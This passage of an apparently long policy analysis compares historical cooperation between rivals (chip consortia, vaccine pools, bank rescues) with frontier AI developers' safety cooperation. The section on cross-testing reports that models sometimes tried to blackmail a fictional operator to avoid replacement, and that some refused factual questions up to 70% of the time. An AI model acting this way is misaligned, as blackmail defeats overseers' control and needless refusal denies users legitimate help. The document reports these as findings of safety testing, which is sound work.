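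Congress had already removed a legal obstacle with the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, which requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason rather than condemn it as illegal per se. If firms notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of agreeing to work together, plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit against the venture can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

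The Act does not protect agreements that restrict what members make or sell. It also does not protect limits on members' research outside the venture, unless those limits are reasonably needed to protect the venture's secrets or results. It therefore helped firms that wanted to do joint research, but not those that wanted to agree to slow down. Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993.

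*Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) notes that joint research grew rapidly after the Act. But the chip makers did not found their consortium until three years later, when they had lost more of the market and the government was willing to pay half the cost. As with the COVID-19 guidance, legal permission probably helped, but it was not the main reason rivals cooperated.

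### SEMATECH changes course

Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) in 1987 and 1988. They accounted for 80% of American chip sales, according to Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992), an article critical of the project. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

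According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, each for between six months and two and a half years. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

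SEMATECH, which did not design or sell chips, at first planned to develop better ways of manufacturing them on its own production lines and share what it learned with its members. But members were reluctant to share their own manufacturing secrets, because a chip maker that knows how to get more working chips out of each silicon wafer has an advantage over its rivals. Flamm and Wang note that members continued to compete through in-house research, which they organised to leak as little as possible to others.

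SEMATECH's members had less to lose by improving the machines they all bought from outside suppliers. The consortium's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. Over roughly the same period, it cut spending on equipment for its own production lines. Several members also tried to manufacture memory chips together, in a venture called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in 1990.

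Non-members could benefit from better machines without having paid towards them. SEMATECH initially made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members the machines it had helped develop. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991. Members kept the right to buy the machines first, which gave them a head start of six to nine months.

The new strategy drove some members away. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment companies. Some smaller firms had never joined, because they couldn't afford the fees or spare their best engineers.

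Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement. The remaining members carried on and, according to Flamm and Wang, paid in more than before. SEMATECH began working with foreign chip makers in 1995, and by the end of the decade it had become International SEMATECH, with eight American and five foreign members. The government's money may have been necessary to bring the rivals together, but they kept cooperating without it. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that cooperation can last once companies have seen that it benefits them.

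### What did the members get for their money?

Irwin and Klenow studied SEMATECH's effect on research spending by comparing six members with 65 other American firms classified as semiconductor companies, using data from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for each firm's age, its usual level of research spending and changes across the industry, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991. This implies that they spent roughly $300 million less on research that year, $2.2 billion instead of $2.5 billion. That is a fall of about 12% for the members, or 9% for all the firms in the sample combined.

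Members could spend less on research and still learn as much. Suppose 14 companies would each have spent $2 million testing the same machine. If they test it once and share the results, together they save $26 million. Irwin and Klenow think SEMATECH mostly saved money in this way. They argue that firms had every reason to do this without a subsidy, but that a subsidy might have been justified if SEMATECH had led them to do valuable research that no firm would have funded alone.

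Flamm and Wang dispute both the reasoning and the numbers. Joint research can lead firms to start projects they would otherwise have skipped, because sharing the early steps can make the later ones affordable. A fall in spending might also mean that some members were relying on others to do the work. When Flamm and Wang reran the original data, they could not reproduce many of the published results, and one estimate was 100 times too large. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making or designing chips. Adding 46 firms and five years of data still left the results very uncertain. Flamm and Wang still think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

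If AI developers pooled their safety research and then spent less on it, outsiders would likewise struggle to tell whether the developers had stopped repeating one another's tests or were each leaving the hard work to the others. In either case, the developers could spend the savings on making their models more capable.

The economists Link, Teece and Finan instead asked members what SEMATECH's completed projects had been worth to them. They concluded that SEMATECH had given members a useful structure for developing important processes, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Their figures were rough because members had never consistently tracked the benefits. When a company wouldn't guess at a benefit, the researchers counted it as zero, so they probably underestimated the returns. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had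 saved $200–300 million through better production.

It is harder to say whether SEMATECH rescued the American chip industry, which recovered at about the time the consortium began. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. These changes may explain most of the recovery. Members kept paying for SEMATECH after 1996, which shows that they found it useful but not that they would have failed without it.

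### Which consortia worked best?

Two consortia are too few to show what makes cooperation succeed, but Japan's government sponsored many more. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 of them, formed between 1980 and 1992. With help from the Japanese Patent Office, they identified the kinds of patent that matched each consortium's goals. They counted members' applications for such patents before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies that hadn't taken part.

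Members patented more, but in the most careful comparison the gain was only about 5%. Consortia did better when they focused on basic research, and when members already worked on similar technologies and so had more to learn from one another. They seemed to do worse when members sold competing products, as theory predicts, but this result disappeared in the strictest tests, so these data do not establish that close rivals make poor research partners.

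Bigger budgets made little difference to a consortium's results. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that design matters more than funding, though they could measure spending only roughly.

The members also protected their own interests. When a technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel programme in-house so they could exploit it as soon as the consortium finished. Many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research, and members' own patenting rose sharply around the time projects ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies were holding back discoveries until they could patent them for themselves.

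American evidence points more strongly to rivalry as a problem. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) examined 142 government-subsidised ventures that began between 1991 and 2001. On average, sales of the resulting products fell far short of the projects' costs. The partners did research together but turned it into products separately, and they often failed to protect their ideas from one another. Adams and Link attribute the poor results to many partners being potential competitors, and argue that ventures between suppliers and their customers are more likely to succeed. The programme was meant for research with low expected profits, so some losses were to be expected. Still, SEMATECH's move towards working with suppliers fits their explanation well.

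In the 1990s and 2000s, Japan tried to repeat the success of the VLSI project, with disappointing results. In *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009), an engineer at one consortium admits that the leading companies had more advanced processes than the consortium. Those companies would use the consortium's work only if their own failed. Two consortia in the same building did nearly the same research because they barely spoke to each other.

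Fujimura thinks changes in the technology also made it harder for companies to separate shared research from the product itself. The VLSI project could concentrate on the machines that drew the circuits, because they largely determined how small the circuits could be. By the 2000s, the choice of material and the design of the transistor depended on each other.

### Cooperating in order to compete

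The five questions have similar answers for the VLSI project and SEMATECH.

| Question | VLSI project | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the danger come from? | IBM | Japanese chip makers |
| What did the firms pool? | Money, researchers and basic research | Money, engineers and research on suppliers' machines |
| Did it touch the product they competed on? | Indirectly, through better ways of making chips | Indirectly, through better machines for making chips |
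| Who paid or compelled them? | The ruling party demanded a joint laboratory, and the state lent 43% of the money | The Defense Department paid about half until 1996, then the members paid |
| How did it end? | On schedule, after four years | It outlasted the subsidy and admitted foreign firms |

Both consortia worked mainly on things that every member needed but none sold. AI developers have similar needs, such as better ways to test models or protect them from theft, and a consortium to meet them seems quite achievable. But separating shared needs from products may be as hard in AI as it became in chip making, because a developer that shares a safety method as useful as reinforcement learning from human feedback may be giving away part of its product.

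The chip makers also faced a very different kind of danger, one that faster progress would solve, and no member had to delay a chip or give up its own research. The closest parallel in AI would be American developers pooling their research to stay ahead of China. They would cooperate more as the stakes rose, as the convergence hypothesis predicts, but they would also speed up the race.

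## When has an emergency failed to bring rivals together?

Rivals can agree that an emergency is serious and still fail to deal with it together. Four attempts broke down at different steps. The founders of U.S. Memories, a planned chip maker, could not raise enough money once the shortage that inspired it ended. The leading vaccine makers never joined a pool for sharing COVID-19 technology. Rich countries joined a scheme for buying vaccines together, but also bought much of the early supply for themselves. In 2008, Wall Street's banks apparently agreed to help rescue Lehman Brothers, but the plan depended on a British buyer that couldn't complete the deal.

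### A chip factory that too few would pay for

In 1988, memory chips were so scarce that some American computer makers had to cut production or raise prices. Japanese companies made most of the chips. In June 1989, seven members of SEMATECH announced that they would found a company to make memory chips in the United States. They were the computer makers IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard and the chip makers Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic.

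The American Institute of Physics's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry* describes a plan for four factories, the first to start production in 1991. Members would invest $500 million and borrow another $500 million. Tech Monitor reported that computer makers would own 70% of the company and chip makers 30%, and that the computer makers would have to buy a minimum number of chips.

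The shortage was easing by the time the venture was announced. A one-megabit chip that had cost $40 in June 1988 cost $14 a year later. The founders put up just $50,000 each at the launch (Los Angeles Times, 1989). *U.S. Memories May Extend Deadline* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that by December they had raised about $170 million and the venture's president, Sanford Kane, had cut his target to $300 million. Kane found no new investors and closed the venture on 15 January 1990. The law professor Anawalt writes in *High Tech* (1990) that many of the founders would not pay either when the time came, so some of the $170 million may only have been promised.

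Free riding, or benefiting from a joint effort without helping to pay for it, helps explain why buyers stayed out. A big new factory would have lowered the price of memory chips for every computer maker, including those that hadn't invested. Investors would have had to keep buying from it even if another supplier offered better or cheaper chips. Apple and Sun Microsystems both refused to join.

The founders also wanted different things. Anawalt points out that chip makers wanted to sell memory at a good profit, while computer makers wanted to buy it as cheaply as possible. Some smaller chip companies saw the venture as a threat to their survival. Government opposition does not seem to have been the problem, since Time's *No Thanks, No Memories* says the venture failed despite the government's approval.

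The companies might not have paid even if they had acted while chips were scarce, because an earlier plan failed during the shortage. The venture capitalist Pierre Lamond asked Apple, Sun, Compaq and Digital Equipment to guarantee the leases on $125 million of buildings and equipment for a memory chip company called Megaram, but none of them signed. "We had lot of promises, a lot of interest, but it was all talk," Lamond said in the Los Angeles Times article *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails*. Digital later backed U.S. Memories, so at least one of the four became more willing. Still, U.S. Memories was already in trouble when the shortage ended, and the end of the shortage probably caused its final collapse.

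A frightening AI incident could also lead developers to announce a joint project within weeks and then lose interest during months of negotiation over who should pay. They would be more likely to follow through if they had settled the terms before the incident.

### Vaccine makers and the technology pool

The World Health Organization (WHO) and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) in May 2020, when the pandemic was only a few months old, so fading urgency can't explain what happened to it. Devex's *WHO and Costa Rica launch COVID-19 Technology Access Pool* reported that 37 countries supported it. The pool invited companies to share their patents, data and know-how so that qualified manufacturers around the world could make more vaccines, tests and treatments. According to WHO's *What is C-TAP*, the licences would be voluntary and non-exclusive, so a company could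 not reserve its technology for one chosen partner.

Drug companies objected from the start. At an industry briefing that week, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and dangerous. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, argued that companies would have no incentive to innovate if nobody protected their intellectual property. A company that expects to give away its successes does have less reason to risk money on research that may fail, but the argument is weaker where governments had already paid for much of the research or ordered the vaccine in advance.

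No major vaccine maker ever contributed to the pool. Its first technology, an antibody test from the Spanish National Research Council, arrived in November 2021, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO secures first COVID-19 vaccine licence from private pharmaceutical company*. In May 2022 the US National Institutes of Health licensed 11 technologies to the pool, including the stabilised spike protein used in existing vaccines (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022). These were valuable, but a manufacturer would have needed much more know-how to copy a finished vaccine.

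The Taiwanese company Medigen was the first private manufacturer to join the WHO's COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), licensing its vaccine in August 2023 (Medical Xpress' *Pharma firm, labs share tech for COVID research equity* (2023)). By then the WHO had already declared the global health emergency over. The WHO later replaced C-TAP with a programme that also covers technologies for other diseases.

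The big vaccine makers shared technology and factories when they could choose their partners and set the terms. AstraZeneca, for example, licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. But the companies rejected an open-ended commitment that gave them nothing definite in return.

Vaccine makers might have found the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) more appealing if it had committed all of them to share their successful vaccines. In May 2020 no company knew whose vaccine would work, so such an agreement could have insured each of them against failure. Under C-TAP, a company that contributed its vaccine had no assurance that its rivals would contribute theirs. AI developers may face the same problem if they make promises one at a time. A promise that takes effect only when named rivals make it too would be less risky, though nobody knows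 whether the vaccine makers would have accepted those terms.

### Governments that bought separately

Governments also put their own interests first when they bought vaccines. The WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 as a joint buyer for the whole world. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would help buy enough to cover 20% of people in 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021, according to Health Policy Watch's *Can COVAX finally deliver on its delayed vaccine promises*.

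COVAX had too little money to order enough vaccine early on. Its rich members made their own deals with manufacturers, and Health Policy Watch argues that COVAX's lack of funds encouraged them. By the time COVAX could afford large orders, wealthy countries had bought much of the early supply, as its partners acknowledged in a statement published by ReliefWeb.

Rich countries could buy doses separately without leaving COVAX. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains that membership gave them "a hedge" because they could still get some doses from COVAX if their own deals fell through or their chosen vaccine did not work against a new variant. Doing both made each country safer, but every early dose it bought separately was one that COVAX couldn't buy.

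In September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses. DispatchLIVE's *Covax slashes vaccine delivery target* (2021) reported that Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, blamed limits on exports from India, manufacturing problems and slow approvals, as well as purchases by rich countries. The shortfall was therefore only partly due to a lack of cooperation.

COVAX missed even the lower forecast. By mid-November, it had shipped only about a quarter of the two billion doses, according to RNZ (2021), and it did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021) found that 98% of people in low-income countries were still unvaccinated that October, while richer countries were giving boosters. COVAX took until the end of 2023 to deliver nearly two billion doses.

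The separate vaccine purchases are a discouraging precedent for cooperation between countries on AI. Many of the governments that made them were on good terms with one another and had no wish to harm the countries left waiting for doses. They were protecting their own citizens, as voters expect. The United States and China face the same pressures and trust each other much less. Either could hedge in the same way, by joining an international agreement on AI while continuing a national programme in case the agreement failed, and this would keep the race going.

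### Two rescues on Wall Street

Banks provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked rivals to rescue a failing firm in 1998 and again in 2008, and only the first rescue succeeded.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet on small differences between interest rates. After a Russian debt crisis shook markets in August 1998, the fund reported that it had lost 52% of its value that year. More than 75 firms had trades with it. If it defaulted, each would try to get out of those trades before prices fell further, and their combined selling would make prices fall faster. In *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998), the president of the New York Fed told Congress that these firms might lose several billion dollars. He was more worried that some credit markets would stop working.

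On 22 September his staff met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which soon brought in the Swiss bank UBS. A larger group gathered that evening. The next day, after an outside offer for the fund had lapsed, 14 firms agreed to invest $3.6 billion, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. The investors took control of the fund and later got their money back.

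McDonough insisted that the New York Fed had pressured nobody and promised nothing. He had reason to play down the Fed's role, because critics were calling the deal a bailout. Even without explicit pressure, a bank would think carefully before refusing an invitation from an institution that helps supervise it.

Two firms refused to contribute, one of them Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades. Three others, including Lehman Brothers, paid less than the rest. If 16 firms had shared the cost equally, each would have paid $225 million. With 14, the average was $257 million, about 14% more. The refusals annoyed the other firms, but they could afford to cover the difference.

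Ten years later, Lehman itself needed rescuing. On Friday, 12 September 2008, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and other officials called the heads of the largest banks to the New York Fed. The New York Fed's *Liquidation Consortium* plan had proposed bringing together the firms that Lehman's failure would hurt most. Barclays, a British bank, was willing to buy Lehman without its worst property assets, and the officials wanted the other banks to finance those assets.

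The banks probably agreed in principle, but accounts differ. Baxter (2010), in *Too Big to Fail*, testified that by Sunday they had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's assets, though they never settled the final structure. Baxter was the New York Fed's chief lawyer and wanted to show that it had come close to saving Lehman. FCIC's *September 2008*, a chapter from the official inquiry into the crisis, first says that the banks failed to agree, but later describes an apparent agreement on Saturday night. It also quotes Lehman's lawyer, who remembered officials telling him, "We have the consortium, but the British government won't do it."

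The plan failed because Barclays had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the purchase was complete. British rules required a shareholder vote first, which might have taken weeks, and the British authorities would not waive it. The finance minister, Alistair Darling, later confirmed that he had vetoed the deal. He did not want to expose British taxpayers to an American bank's risks, according to Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

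Size was one important difference between the two rescues. LTCM needed $3.6 billion, while Lehman had assets of about $600 billion and nobody was sure what they were worth. CNN Money's *Lehman's books get scrubbed* reported that experts from four banks valued property assets with a face value of $40 billion at only about $25 billion. That left a gap of about $15 billion, or roughly $1 billion for each bank. The FCIC says the banks' experts could not agree on whether Lehman was solvent. Like players in the experiments with an uncertain threshold, the banks risked paying a great deal without preventing the disaster.

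The banks were also much more worried about their own survival in 2008. During the week before the meeting, JP Morgan had demanded billions of dollars from Lehman to protect itself, which left Lehman with less cash. Over the weekend, Merrill Lynch's chief executive, John Thain, concluded that Lehman would fail and that Merrill would be next. He arranged to sell Merrill to Bank of America, which had also considered buying Lehman. Citigroup's chief executive asked whether the group would discuss AIG, a huge insurer that was also in trouble. A bank that spent $1 billion on Lehman might soon be asked to help rescue another firm, or need the money itself.

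The 2008 financial crisis fits poorly with the hypothesis that rivals converge as the stakes rise. The danger to the financial system was greater than in 1998, but it also gave each bank more reason to hold on to its money. According to CNN Money's *The gloves come off*, BNP Paribas and Bank of New York were unsure about joining the other banks, and JP Morgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told them, "You're either in the club or you're not."

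The prospect of public money gave the banks another reason to hold out. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve had lent about $29 billion to help JP Morgan buy Bear Stearns, and the banks could hope it would lend again. Paulson told them there would be no government money for Lehman. Lehman's lawyer thought the government was playing a game of chicken, and he may have been right. The FCIC found that one of the New York Fed's plans for the meeting called for officials to decide in advance how much they would lend and to keep that from the banks. AI developers that expect governments to step in eventually may likewise wait instead of making sacrifices themselves.

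But the banks' money would not have been enough. Baxter says the New York Fed had no legal power to give an unlimited, unsecured guarantee in place of Barclays, although the FCIC also lists politics among the reasons the government decided not to rescue Lehman. Foreign banks had also helped rescue LTCM, but that deal did not require a foreign government to waive its rules.

### Why the attempts failed

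Timing, free riding, the convener's power and how the danger was shared all mattered, but to different degrees in each case. LTCM is included for comparison.

| Case | Timing | Free riding | Convener's power | How evenly was the danger shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Memories | The shortage eased before the founders raised the money | Buyers could gain from lower prices without investing | The founders could only persuade others | Unevenly, since shortages hurt computer makers but raised prices for chip makers |
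| C-TAP | It began before any vaccine had proved itself | Companies could use others' technology without contributing their own | The WHO could only ask | Unevenly, since vaccine makers had plenty of customers |
| COVAX | Its money arrived after rich countries had placed orders | Rich members kept it as a backup while buying separately | It could not stop members from buying elsewhere | Unevenly, since rich countries could outbid poor ones |
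| Lehman | The banks had one weekend | Some banks hesitated, and all could hope for public money | American officials could press the banks, but not Britain | Widely, but some banks were much weaker than others |
| LTCM | The firms acted before the fund defaulted | Two firms refused and three paid less | The New York Fed brought the firms together | Fairly evenly among the main lenders and trading partners |

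The most useful difference between these cases may be who was in danger. C-TAP and COVAX depended on sacrifices from companies and countries that were much safer than the people the schemes were supposed to help, whereas LTCM's rescuers were protecting themselves. An AI system that escaped human control might threaten every developer, which would favour cooperation. But if criminals used a model to attack hospitals, most of the victims would be outside the industry, and the model's developer might have less reason to slow down.

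Neither these failures nor the successful drug alliances and research consortia are a random sample. Well-known successes and failures leave plenty of records, while a proposal dropped after two phone calls usually leaves none. Counting cases therefore can't show how often emergencies bring rivals together. Looking only at failures can also make ordinary obstacles seem decisive. SEMATECH succeeded even though companies that had paid nothing towards it benefited from the machines it helped to improve, and the LTCM rescue succeeded even though two firms refused to help.

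Free riding could do more damage to a restraint agreement between AI developers than it did to the rescue of the hedge fund LTCM. Two firms refused to join that rescue, but the 14 that took part could make up for them by paying a little more. If four AI developers slow down and a fifth races ahead, the four can't make up for it by slowing down even more.

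## Do AI rivals share safety information, tests and standards?

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety, mostly in ways that require little sacrifice. They warn one another about attacks on their models, two of them have tested each other's systems, and three are planning a body to write common safety standards. They were doing much more of this by the end of 2026 than in 2023, though governments requested or hosted many of the larger steps.

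### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop good safety practices, support research and share information about risks. A week earlier, President Biden had met with them and three other companies to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024.

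The members took until March 2025 to agree on how to exchange information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that they had spent the previous year working out with their lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
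- threats to models, such as people trying to steal or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities of the models themselves

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can sign the agreement and still withhold an alarming discovery. Warnings about dangerous capabilities are probably the hardest to give, because a developer that tells its rivals what its newest system can do also tells them roughly how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this knowledge can make a close race riskier.

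About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds. The Forum gave no figures, and its examples were collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and better safety procedures, which members give up fairly little by sharing. Members also used the exchange to write test questions and guidance for handling requests that could serve either honest research or an attack. In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing, so its members may still be withholding some information.

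The Frontier Model Forum's research spending has been modest. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says it allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund, which also had charitable donors. Some of this money paid for a test of models' knowledge of practical virology. The semiconductor companies in SEMATECH paid about ten times as much every year, in late-1980s dollars.

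American developers have also joined forces against Chinese competitors that copy their models, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*. The competitors use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. This can reproduce perhaps 80–90% of the larger model's performance with far less computing power. Developers would want to stop this even if AI were perfectly safe. Like the chip makers, they are cooperating against a common competitor, so sharing more information doesn't necessarily mean they are more worried about safety.

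### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to customers, but each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

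Each company found problems in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with harmful requests, including requests about drugs and terrorist attacks. In contrived scenarios, every model tested from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being replaced. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On some factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

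This was useful, because a company that writes its own safety tests can overlook the same problems in its tests as in its models. It also seems to have been the two companies' own idea, which makes it better evidence for the convergence hypothesis than anything they did at a government's invitation. But the only downsides for the companies were the staff time it took and some bad publicity. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, the successor to the models Anthropic tested, nearly three weeks before the results appeared.

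In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarking. The two companies could therefore continue their safety work during a commercial dispute, which is encouraging, but it also shows how narrow their cooperation was.

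No second exchange on the same terms is widely known. Anthropic continued to test rivals' models and publish comparisons, but anyone can do that with a public model without the rival's agreement.

### Promises made to governments

AI companies made their strictest promise early, at a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Sixteen companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model.

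A company that kept this promise might have to give up a very valuable product. But each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them, and nobody could penalise it for getting this wrong. The leading American developers published plans, while several other signatories missed the February 2025 deadline. The vaccine makers had made a similar pledge, but a regulator could refuse their applications if they were weak.

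The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, concerns how companies supervise themselves. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
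2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work and receives reports on it.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of these practices. Outside audits could still be a real change if the auditors are independent and get enough access. But none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how soon a company may release it.

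Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI launched more autonomous products, including a personal assistant, without violating anything it had signed.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

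The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they weren't against voluntary promises in general. They may have disliked the terms, or they may have had less reason to please the French government than their own. These absences matter for a scheme of shared alerts, because a warning is most useful if every company that could repeat the accident receives it.

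### A standards body of their own

Common standards could burden developers more than any of these promises, since they might have to delay releasing a model that failed an agreed test. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By July, each had published a detailed proposal.

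The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, but they disagreed over who should be in charge, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

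The companies then began discussing a body like the one Hassabis had suggested. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks started before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging restraint. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) adds that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the work to airlines' cooperation on safety.

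Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers remained undefined. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had opened.

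The developers originally wanted the government involved. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public-private body. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected to new rules. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. The developers had not settled whether the new body would run its own tests or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office.

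Standards could also help the companies that write them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to complete a complicated certification process, while a start-up might not. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He supports guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them.

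Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. The leading developers might want a standard that keeps newcomers out even if they thought the danger was exaggerated. A body that could delay its own founders' models would be much better evidence that the founders were willing to make sacrifices.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of five large developers and found many ideas but no clear rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the three companies behind the planned body all called again for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. That suggests they don't expect their own standards to be enough.

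### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography protects bank accounts, private messages and software updates, so a new way of breaking it could harm nearly everyone, including AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called their joint statement "rare".

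In the statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They kept their methods secret and restricted access to the findings. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both moved up the date for switching their own systems to newer encryption without these weaknesses, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

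This fits the modest version of the convergence hypothesis quite well, since two fierce competitors found something dangerous and neither rushed to publish it. Secrecy also required some coordination, because if one company had published its methods, the other's silence would have achieved little. Scientific credit was at stake too. Anthropic had recently published other papers on cryptography, so it does not routinely keep such work secret.

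But each company would probably have done most of this alone. Publishing a method of attack would have endangered its own systems and made it responsible for whatever criminals did next. Switching to safer encryption is expensive, but the company that pays for it gets the protection. This was close to the harmony game described earlier, in which caution is the best choice whatever the rival does. Much of each company's cooperation was also with the government rather than with its rival. Neither company has said whether it showed the other its results.

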